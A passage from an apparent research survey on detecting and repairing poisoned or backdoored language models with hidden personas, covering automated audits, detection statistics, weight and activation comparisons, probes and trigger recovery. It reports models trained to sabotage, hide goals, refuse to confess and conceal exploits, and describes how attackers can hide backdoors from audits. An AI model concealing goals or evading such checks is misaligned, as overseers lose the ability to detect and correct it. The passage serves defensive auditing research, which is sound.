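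A team that has the training data can list the subjects, layout and typical wording of each source, then write a version of every question to match each one. The library would write its questions as forum posts, catalogue searches and emails to staff. Words that a frequency filter flagged are also worth trying, even if nobody could tell whether an attacker had added them. A few questions about Port Hollis would have triggered the sea captain persona. Someone without the data has to guess what the sources look like from the developer's description of them.

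Some cues are hard to guess even with the training data. *Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment that added an instruction during training to keep models from adopting the Hitler persona. Some of the models still claimed to be Hitler when given the original formatting trigger and a system prompt that stated the opposite of that instruction or merely shared a few words with it. The paper also describes an Anthropic experiment in which safety training removed misalignment on chat-style tests but left up to 70% of the earlier misalignment on some tests of agent tasks.

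Part of the search for cues can run automatically. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool called SURF that needs only chat access to the model under test. A language model first describes features of prompts from a training dataset, such as technical vocabulary or a demand for a one-word answer. In each round, SURF combines up to five features into each of about 360 new prompts, and a judge scores the responses from 0 to 100 for a fault that the auditor has described. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature *a* a weight:

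*w*(*a*) = Σ *s*ⱼ, summed over the saved prompts *j* that contain the feature

Here *s*ⱼ is the score for prompt *j*. The next round uses features with a high weight more often. In leading models of the time, the search found faults that depended on incidental features of a prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, told a user that a correct sum was wrong and then gave the same sum as the right answer. Rewording the prompts reduced the failure rates only slightly, so the faults didn't depend on one exact phrasing.

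SURF relies on partial successes. It could move from a prompt about cooking fish to other prompts about the sea because some early prompts would score slightly higher than the rest. If a poisoned model answers every prompt without the secret phrase as a clean model would, the scores of those prompts can't guide SURF toward the phrase.

### How many answers to collect

If a model gives misaligned answers at a rate *p*, the number of independent answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

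*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to rates from *Conditional misalignment*. All of them come from GPT-4o models and from prompts that contain the right cue.

| Training and test | Rate of misaligned answers | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, coding prompt | 22.3% | 12 |
| 20% poisonous recipes, bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% | 33 |
| 20% poisonous recipes, money in the maritime industry | 4.3% | 69 |
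| 20% poisonous recipes, guests for a seafood dinner | 1.4% | 213 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations, coding prompt | 0.41% | 730 |

The 0.41% rate is an average over eight questions, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of them. If those two questions produced all the misaligned answers, the rate averaged about 1.6% on those two and zero on the other six. An auditor who picked one of those six and asked it 730 times would find nothing, so asking many different questions is better than repeating a few.

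The number of answers needed also grows with the number of contexts. An auditor testing 50 contexts needs 3,450 answers to look for a 4.3% rate in each, and 36,500 to look for a 0.41% rate. A judge model can score that many, though a person can't read them all.

These numbers hold only if a clean model never gives a bad answer. If the judge flags 1% of a clean model's answers and 4.3% of the suspect model's, a single flagged answer proves little, and the auditor has to compare the two rates. With about 370 answers from each model, the auditor has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, by the usual formula for comparing proportions.

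If the persona appears only with its trigger, the probability *p* that a prompt reveals it is zero for every prompt without the trigger. Testing more of these prompts doesn't help, because even a million good answers to them are no evidence about what the model does when the trigger is present.

### How much the auditor has to know

Lamerton and Roger ran the most direct test of such audits, using their three models with a hidden loyalty to one politician (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). The loyalty appeared about 70% of the time in the right kind of conversation, so an auditor who recreated such a conversation would soon see it. The researchers varied how much the auditor knew at the start.

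| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the conditions that activate this loyalty |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician it serves |
| 5 | Both the conditions and the politician |

They first tried five static techniques, which use prepared prompts and don't adapt to the model's answers:

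- asking directly whom the model serves, and when
- writing the first words of the model's answer, so that it has to continue a confession
- doing the same with the first words of a private planning note
- removing the chat format, so that the model continues a plain text about an assistant with a secret loyalty
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

The researchers ran ten prompts for each technique, three times each. A judge model flagged 106 possible detections, and the researchers confirmed 71 of them by hand.

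At levels 1 to 3, the detection rate was 0% for every technique and model. The table gives the rates at levels 4 and 5, each based on 30 answers.

| Technique | 1.5 billion, level 4 / 5 | 7 billion, level 4 / 5 | 32 billion, level 4 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% / 7% | 17% / 13% | 10% / 33% |
| Started answer | 0% / 0% | 0% / 17% | 0% / 13% |
| Started planning note | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 17% |
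| Plain text | 3% / 3% | 0% / 20% | 13% / 17% |
| Model writes both sides | 10% / 13% | 0% / 10% | 7% / 3% |

The highest rate at level 4, 17%, is only five answers out of 30. Zero out of 30 is also weak evidence, since its 95% confidence interval reaches 11%. Combining the five techniques gives zero out of 150 for each model at each of the first three levels, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

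The zeros partly reflect what the researchers counted. An admission had to name the right politician, conditions and behaviour, so vague confessions didn't count. Most of the static prompts also asked the model to describe its loyalty and didn't recreate the situation that activates it. A model can apparently show a behaviour readily and still hardly ever describe it, since the version trained without counterexamples often misfired but static detection at levels 1 to 3 was still 0%.

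Lamerton and Roger then used Petri, an open-source automated auditor that can adapt to the answers it gets. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at levels 1 to 3, and the scores stayed close to those of clean models through level 4.

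The result at level 3 probably understates what an auditor who knows the activating conditions could do. Petri's instructions at that level called for an open-ended search and included no list of names. An auditor could instead recreate the conditions for each politician in turn. Testing 100 politicians with 20 conversations each would take 2,000 conversations, which a company could afford. If the auditor also had to guess the conditions from 50 candidates, the total would rise to 100,000. Lamerton and Roger consider a search over both lists too expensive and suggest starting with the most plausible threats.

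### False alarms on clean models

At level 5, Petri played angry supporters of the politician who wanted to take extreme action. The researchers read the transcripts and found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the three poisoned models, from smallest to largest. But the clean 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. An auditor who tested only the poisoned version would have reported a loyalty, even though the clean version looked more loyal on the same test. A small model with weak safeguards may go along with almost any insistent user.

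The static techniques had no confirmed false alarms on clean models, even at level 5. For Petri's more realistic conversations, an auditor needs a control that separates loyalty to one person from general compliance. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audits of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. In the static tests, the detection rate was 18% for the politician the model was trained to favor and 4% to 8% for the others. Each rate comes from 50 answers, so the smallest difference could be chance, but the favored politician also stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The same comparison at level 4 showed no clear difference.

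Full knowledge didn't guarantee success either. The three models trained on diluted data had shown the loyalty in more than half of the prepared test conversations. When Petri audited them at level 5, the loyalty appeared in none of 20 conversations with two of the models and in three of 20 with the other. The prepared conversations apparently resembled the training data in some way that Petri's simulated conversations didn't.

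More realistic simulations might close some of this gap. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their "realism win rate", which measures how hard audit transcripts are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating on coding tasks, the fault they were looking for, didn't change significantly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also added measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested, along with 70 new scenarios.

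### Audits that found more

Several audits in 2025 and 2026 had much better results, usually because the auditor had more access or an easier target. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on unrelated tasks, which makes them similar to models with a triggered persona. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who didn't know which model was which identified all five correctly within a two-hour limit.

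The automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores no worse than those of the benign models, and their written summaries didn't flag sabotage. The scores for individual transcripts did flag it, and the researcher found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring ones. The sabotage didn't stand out in the averages because all five models also misbehaved erratically in ways unrelated to it. An audit that relies only on summary scores can therefore miss a persona that is visible in individual transcripts.

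This auditor had two advantages that a defender may lack. He knew the possible fault was sabotage of Anthropic, so he knew roughly which contexts to test. The sabotaging models had also not been trained to hide their behaviour, and it appeared in some coding tasks unrelated to the company.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a harder collection of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Audits succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of plain text for the target to continue. That tool requires control over the model's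 raw input text, which many commercial chat services don't offer.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession. Their average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Investigators also had some help, because each audit used the system prompt under which the model had its hidden behaviour, so they didn't have to find that prompt themselves.

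In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an investigator agent tried to find a goal that a model had been trained to hide. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%, partly because a single agent tended to stick to its first theory. The agents could search the training data and examine the model's internal activity, and Anthropic considered both kinds of access key to success. A separate agent that relied on hundreds of probing conversations found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

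### Training a model to report its own behaviour

A model's ordinary description of itself is unreliable. Insecure-code models, for example, have called themselves aligned. Researchers have therefore tried training models to describe themselves more accurately. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of one model and gave each a known behaviour. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can add this adapter to a suspect model derived from the same original.

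On AuditBench, an investigator with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the advantage may be slight. The adapter also described two behaviours less often when the original model already had them (8% and 10% of answers) than when they came from later fine-tuning (22% and 26%), a weakness that matters for poisoned pretraining.

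False reports are a further problem. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the adapter on eight fine-tuned models, including a control without a hidden behaviour. In 59% of its answers, the adapter described behaviours that the models did not have. For two of the models, that share was at least 99%, and the adapter identified almost no real behaviours.

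Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The hit rate averaged 66%, compared with 39% for the general adapter, and the share of invented answers fell to 29%. Their method worked on a model that switched to French after a secret marker, even though the questions never included the marker. It also produced a description of a general tendency to give dangerous advice from a model trained on poisonous fish recipes. However, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge classed as describing general tendencies of this kind.

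This method needs both the model's parameters and the dataset, so it suits a team that has fine-tuned a model on bought data. It may also depend on poison being common in the dataset. The adapter learns from an average over at most 500 training examples, and 30% of the examples for the French model contained the marker. If 100 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a random 500 would contain at least one poisoned example only about 40% of the time, and the average would hardly reflect it.

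Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a second, "honest" persona into a model. This persona stays inactive until the main persona has answered, then reviews the answer. The method reached 96% accuracy on a model trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and hide that it was doing so, compared with close to 0% in Anthropic's earlier tests. The result covers one model, and the auditor must be able to fine-tune the model being tested.

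### Is a persona shift easier to find than a narrow backdoor?

Questioning should reveal a bad character more easily than a narrow payload, because the character should show in many kinds of answer, while the payload may appear in only one. Several results support this for models without a trigger. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a misaligned model with its original on 1,000 ordinary user prompts and had a language model list the differences. The list included a tendency to give harmful advice, even though it appeared in only 3.4% of cases and nobody had named the fault in advance. In AuditBench, plain chat reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these traits appear in ordinary answers.

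The same two studies also show the limits of questioning. Kempf and colleagues examined a second model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. Their method missed this assumption because it never surfaced in the model's answers. AuditBench includes models that give uniformly positive feedback, but only to Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models when it used a tool that made them write the user's messages. The models invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the cue and allowed the investigator to test it.

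The chance that one audit answer exposes a hidden behaviour is roughly *c* × *r*, where *c* is the chance that the prompt contains the trigger and *r* is the chance that the behaviour appears when the trigger is present. If the behaviour needs no trigger, *c* is 1, and a persona that shows in 3.4% of ordinary answers takes about 87 answers to find with 95% probability. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a persona that appears 94% of the time when triggered takes about 320,000 answers. The plum-jam recipe would take as many at the same rate, so a persona's breadth doesn't make it easier to find when its trigger is rare, as with the persona switch of Su and colleagues.

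A persona's breadth still helps an auditor if its cue is broad too, as it was for the fish-recipe model and the saboteurs, because an auditor who tries varied contexts may find the cue by chance. Unintended cues are often broad, but an attacker can narrow a cue with counterexamples. Once the auditor has found the cue, a broad persona is also easier to confirm because many different questions will reveal it. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore usually add contexts before adding questions about character.

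## Looking for the persona inside the model

An auditor who can only chat with a model has to find a prompt that brings the persona out. Someone with the model's files can also record its activations while it answers and, if they have an earlier version, compare the two sets of parameters. A team that did its own fine-tuning has both versions, and someone who downloaded an open model can often get its base model, but a customer of a commercial chat service normally gets neither. This access would be most valuable if it could expose a hidden persona without the trigger.

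### Known persona features as an early warning

The simplest internal test measures a feature that researchers already associate with bad character. Wang and colleagues used the toxic persona feature they had found in GPT-4o. They measured how much more active the feature became after fine-tuning, and the average over 44 test questions separated every misaligned model in their collection from every aligned one, as did the result from a single question. The test wasn't fully independent because they had used nine of the misaligned models to pick the feature, although they say one would have been enough to find it.

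The feature can also give an early warning. It was substantially more active when insecure code or bad health advice made up just 5% of the training data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Its activity also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the bad persona was probably one of the largest changes in the model. They also ranked features using only prompts from the training data, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million, a list short enough for a person to read through. A team that wants to use such a feature as an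 alarm should first fine-tune several copies of the model on trusted data to learn how much the feature's activation changes when nothing is wrong.

### When the persona has a trigger

None of these models had a trigger, but Su and colleagues' persona switch version of Qwen2.5-14B did. They measured its activity along the evil persona vector. Without the trigger, the activity stayed near baseline while the model wrote its answers. With the trigger, it rose sharply, and answers with more of this activity also showed a stronger evil trait.

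They saw the same pattern with harmful requests, but there they compared triggered requests that succeeded with untriggered ones that failed, so they can't separate the trigger's effect from that of a successful attack. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also points out that they never steered or removed the vector, so their evidence is correlational. That is enough to build a monitor, but the monitor would raise an alert only after someone had supplied the trigger.

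If a persona is perfectly hidden, the model's activity on a prompt without the trigger shows no sign of it. The parameters still differ from the original ones, because training stored the persona in them. A method that reads activity may therefore need the trigger, while one that compares parameters may work without it. In practice, a hidden behaviour can leave a trace in the model's activity on ordinary prompts, so experiments are needed to show how far this reasoning holds.

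### Comparing the model before and after training

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested both approaches on the same models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared each result with the original model, without using the triggers. For the parameters, they subtracted matching matrices and split the difference into simpler parts:

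Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(original) = Σ *σ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

The parts are ordered by size. When activity inside a layer matches the pattern *v*ᵢ, the suspect model adds an extra amount of the direction *u*ᵢ to its activations, in proportion to the strength *σ*ᵢ. The researchers translated the leading directions into the words each one makes more probable, without running any prompts through the suspect model.

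To compare the models' activity, they used a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran both models on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, took the difference between the two models' average activations, and translated it into words in the same way.

A good result puts a word that describes the payload near the top of a list of 72,558 words. In the table, the first rank in each pair is for a plain backdoor. The second is for a version in which the researchers also penalised certain telltale words during training, so that the backdoor would leave less trace on prompts without the trigger.

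| Payload and trigger | Rank from parameters | Rank from activity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence, rare string | 2, 3 | 105, 25,543 |
| Facts about whales, rare string | 1, 1 | 2, 368 |
| Facts about whales, any question on classical music | 4, 3 | 40, 2,694 |
| Negative view of a public figure, any question about him | 20, 1 | 2,126, 4,491 |
| Help with harmful requests, rare word, full fine-tuning | 7, 4 | 3,731, 1,294 |
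| Help with harmful requests, rare word, low-rank fine-tuning | 1, 3 | 23,906, 15,162 |

The second row shows that an activity comparison can work without the trigger. The model mentioned whales in 0% of its ordinary answers, but training had left a trace strong enough for the comparison to rank a whale word second. When the researchers trained the trace away, the word fell to 368th. In a comparison of the two models' output probabilities, it fell even further, from first to below 8,500th. The parameter comparison still ranked it first.

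Other disguises defeat the parameter comparison. An attacker can reorder and rescale a layer's internal units so that the model behaves exactly as before but its parameters look different throughout. This moved the whale word from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read activations, not those that write to them, moved it to 261st. The activity comparison still ranked the word 2nd in the first case and 1st in the second, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use both comparisons. All these disguises require control over the training or the finished file, so an outsider who only contributes data can't apply them directly. They are still a serious concern for someone who downloads a checkpoint.

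A persona may be harder to identify from a word list than a topic such as whales. The sea captain persona would probably add words such as "ship" and "sailor" to the list, but flattery has a less distinctive vocabulary. Helping with harmful requests has no characteristic words, so the researchers looked for words used in refusals. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. With low-rank fine-tuning, the refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison therefore showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

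The poisoned examples in these experiments made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large and mostly honest dataset, the leading directions might reflect only the honest part. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) provide some evidence on rarer data in *Watch the Weights*. They split up the parameter changes in three popular chat models in the same way, ran a million transcripts through each model, and had GPT-5.1 describe the transcripts at the extremes of each direction. In OLMo, whose training data is public, three of about 1,000 directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, although only about 0.1% of the training examples they sampled had such content. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples, yet no direction's description mentioned it. This method can therefore reveal rare training data, but not reliably.

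*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to compare a suspect model with a clean one without needing the exact original model. The researchers trained a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because the trigger was missing from these prompts, the clean model learned to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then looked for new prompts on which the two models still differed.

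One of their test models comes close to a triggered persona shift, since it turns inappropriately romantic when a user reveals acute emotional distress. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed. For this backdoor, the ranking scored 0.75, compared with 1 for a ranking that puts all the relevant groups at the top and an average of 0.28 for a random order. Prompts with the trigger scored 7.7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but prompts that nearly matched it scored only 0.9 above, so an auditor of this model would need prompts that contain the trigger. A varied collection will probably include users in distress, but not an arbitrary secret phrase. Any ranking puts some groups at the top, so the auditor should rank the same prompts for a clean model before treating the first few as suspicious.

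### Probes and alarms during use

A *probe* is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on sleeper agents, models trained to behave well or badly depending on a trigger, such as the year given in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that they computed a direction *u* at one layer and gave each prompt the score *h* · *u*, where *h* is the activation at the prompt's last token. The examples used to find *u* contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the AUROC above 99%, which means that a prompt that would set off the bad behaviour almost always scored higher than a normal one.

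These probes work even if nobody knows the trigger, but only when the trigger is in the prompt. A company can use them to detect that a user has just activated a sleeper agent, but not to rule out a sleeper agent before releasing a model.

Later tests had mixed results. Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes for a model that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but didn't fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. A direction taken from the parameter changes separated those prompts cleanly. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models that switch language, but the researchers had used the known triggers to find those features.

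*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage outperformed every monitor that read only the text of a model's actions. It also warns that false alarms could be a problem in real use, and that a probe may find nothing if the damage comes from a malicious persona that isn't active during the test. The second warning fits Su and colleagues' measurements.

Zhong and Raghunathan used their parameter directions to build an alarm. They recorded the normal range of activity along each direction on ordinary conversations, then flagged any input that fell outside it. By the end of the model's answer, the alarm had flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations in eight of nine setups and 67% in the ninth. The researchers think the ordinary conversations used to calibrate the ninth alarm often contained that model's trigger words, and the alarm worked much better when they repeated the test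 with other words. A defender should therefore calibrate the alarm on conversations that an attacker couldn't have influenced, because a trigger that appears during calibration becomes part of the normal range.

False alarm rates on ordinary conversations were between 0.2% and 0.7%. They fall as the alarm sees more data, for a simple reason. If *n* ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction is at most about 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

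2*t* ÷ *n*

The method uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. The formula guarantees a rate below 1% after about 256,000 conversations, though the actual rate can be much lower.

If one conversation in 100,000 contains the trigger, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% to 0.7% means 200 to 700 false alarms for each conversation that contains it. The alarm is therefore more useful for choosing which conversations a judge model should read than for blocking users automatically.

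### Recovering an unknown trigger

An auditor who recovers the trigger can try it and watch what the model does. The Microsoft scanner described earlier, which gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, is one of the few methods with both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The false alarm rate is still uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would pass all 13 about 5% of the time. For backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output varies more, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

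In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows what the attacker wants the trigger to do, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. In a post about the project, Hughes and colleagues report that they could not detect backdoors from the internal direction for the attacker's goal. For a trigger that stops a model refusing harmful requests, this is the direction linked to refusal. Its strength in each layer was nearly the same in backdoored and clean models, and the small gaps in some models weren't usable.

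They measured the strength of the direction, not how active it was on triggered prompts, so their result doesn't conflict with Su and colleagues' finding. But it suggests that a defender who suspects a particular trait can't expect its direction to look different.

An automatic search that repeatedly adjusts a short string to produce the bad behaviour also failed to find the planted trigger, though it did find general jailbreaks. A variant that also tried to change the refusal direction did no better. Adding a measure of how each candidate word affects the model's reliance on the parameters behind refusal raised the trigger recovery rate from 0% to 42%.

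The most successful method was to try words one at a time. Hughes and colleagues attached each of about 24,000 candidate words to about 150 prompts and ranked the words by attack success rate. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but they had included the trigger among the candidates. A scan of this size takes 3.6 million answers, and trying every ordered pair of words would take about 86 billion, so the method suits single-word triggers. For a persona, it would also need a judge that can recognise the trait.

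Some other words worked as well as the planted triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers. An auditor may therefore expose a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact phrase. Hughes and colleagues add that unusually high susceptibility to jailbreaks is a sign that something is wrong with a model.

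*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. Its payload, agreeing with whatever answer the user suggests, is closer to a persona trait than most. The method calculates how strongly the parameter changes act on each token *t*, giving a raw score *s*(*t*). Raw scores are misleading because every fine-tuning run tends to amplify the same tokens, and the rankings from two unrelated clean runs had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned models:

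*z*(*t*) = [*s*(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)] ÷ *σ*(*t*)

Here *μ*(*t*) and *σ*(*t*) are the average and standard deviation of that token's score in the clean models. Suppose "library" scores 20, with a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 1. "Hollis" scores 12, with a clean average of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.4. "Library" has the higher raw score, but its *z* is 1, compared with 5 for "Hollis".

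The top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and a related detection test flagged none of six clean models. Naming a decoy phrase that the model had learned alongside honest answers counted as a failure. The decoys matter because Petrowitsch and colleagues also read triggers from parameters, and the trigger phrase ranked high even in their harmless control models. Parameters can show which phrases a model learned to recognize in training, but finding out what each phrase does still requires testing.

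An attacker who controls the training can defeat this method as well. Adding a penalty on the detection score reduced recovery to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time. The experiments don't cover models much above a billion parameters, and the paper cites other work in which the AUROC for detecting poisoned adapters from their parameters fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Cryptographers have proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the parameters directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. Those proofs don't cover an attacker who only supplies training data.

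Accidental triggers are easier to look for when the auditor has the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models trained with an added instruction that asks for or explains the bad behaviour. This is meant to keep the behaviour from appearing when the instruction is absent. The prompts that most strongly brought the behaviour back produced activations similar to those in the training context, and this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than text similarity did. A team could rank thousands of candidate prompts by their activation similarity to the training context and test the model on the closest ones first.

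### The methods side by side

The experiments partly support the expected difference between comparing activity and comparing parameters. Parameter comparisons worked without the trigger, but activity comparisons did so only when the backdoor detectably changed the model's activity on ordinary text. No experiment in the table compared the parameters of a model with a triggered persona like the one Su and colleagues built.

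| Method | Access needed | Is the trigger needed? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known persona feature or vector | Activations, and a clean version for comparison | Not for a persona that is always on; apparently yes for a triggered one | Wang and colleagues: separated all their models, and rose at 5% bad data. Su and colleagues: rose only with the trigger |
| Activity comparison on ordinary text | Activations of the suspect and the original | No, if the backdoor leaves a trace | Petrowitsch and colleagues: whale word 2nd, or 368th with the trace removed |
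| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations of the suspect, and any suitable clean model | Not known in advance, but test prompts must contain it or come close | Ranking score of 0.75 for the romantic backdoor, against 0.28 by chance |
| Parameter comparison | Parameters of the suspect and the original | No | Petrowitsch and colleagues: payload word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings; one control looked the same |
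| Probe | Activations during use | Not known in advance, but must be in the prompt | MacDiarmid and colleagues: AUROC above 99%; weaker in a later test |
| Alarm built from parameter changes | Both sets of parameters, and activations during use | Not known in advance, but must be in the prompt | Zhong and Raghunathan: 93% to 100% detected in eight of nine setups, 67% in the other; false alarms below 1% |
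| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files, to run it and read its activity | No | 36 of 41 backdoored models detected; none of 13 clean ones flagged |
| Trying words one at a time | Many answers from the model, and knowledge of the payload | Not known in advance, but must be among the candidates | Hughes and colleagues: recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective |
| Reading the trigger from parameters | Both sets of parameters, and about five clean fine-tuned models | No | 14 of 14 triggers partly recovered in small models; none of six clean models flagged |

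## Repairing a poisoned model and deciding whether to release it

A team that finds a bad persona can train the model further on good data, repeat the suspect training with a prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, or return to a version that never saw the suspect data. Further training is usually the cheapest option but also the easiest to overrate, because a persona may not show up in any ordinary test and still appear when a prompt contains the right cue.

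### Further training on good data

Wang and colleagues misaligned a GPT-4o model by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it again on correct answers. About 200 correct answers were enough to suppress the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* describes a similar repair that used far more good data and an additional test, which used a system prompt with instructions to write the answer inside Python code.

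| | Wang and colleagues | *Conditional misalignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | 35 updates of four examples each | 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations |
| Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | 0.1% after secure code, 0.5% after health advice | Near 0% |
| Misaligned answers with the coding prompt | – | 0.41%, about ten times the ordinary rate |

The results agree on ordinary questions, the only test they share. The 0.41% comes from a cue that Wang and colleagues' main test didn't include. As with diluted training data, good conversations without that cue do little to weaken its link to the bad character.

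A rough calculation supports this explanation. In the original insecure-code experiment, coding cues raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65%, which multiplies the odds of a bad answer by

(0.65 ÷ 0.35) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 7.4

If retraining lowers the odds by the same factor everywhere and doesn't change the cue's effect, an ordinary rate of 0.04% would become 0.3% with the cue, close to the measured 0.41%. The match could be luck, because the counts are small. Out of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions in each of three training runs), 0.04% is about one answer and 0.41% is about ten.

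Retraining still removed most of the problem. The GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code had a rate of 22.3% under the same coding prompt. Later training on good data alone may work better than mixing because it keeps the good and bad examples separate.

Good data probably repairs more of the damage when it comes from the suspect context. Wang and colleagues found that the model they retrained on secure code wrote less insecure code than the one they retrained on health advice. The library should therefore include good answers that match the suspect forum pages in layout and subject. More training may also be necessary, since some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 updates.

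Other experiments have had mixed results with this repair. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tried 12 retraining datasets on models misaligned in 12 different ways. Misalignment was low after most retraining runs in all three models tested (7 to 14 billion parameters), whether or not the good data resembled the bad. But in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), most retraining methods did little to make versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 safer. One method also cut Llama's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8. The two papers measured different kinds of harm, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a team can't assume that a few hundred examples will be enough to repair its own model.

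A quick recovery can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice and then retrained it on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 examples and stayed well behaved when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the retrained model again. The study covers only one model, but matching the length and format of the good and bad answers is an easy precaution.

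### Explaining the bad behaviour away

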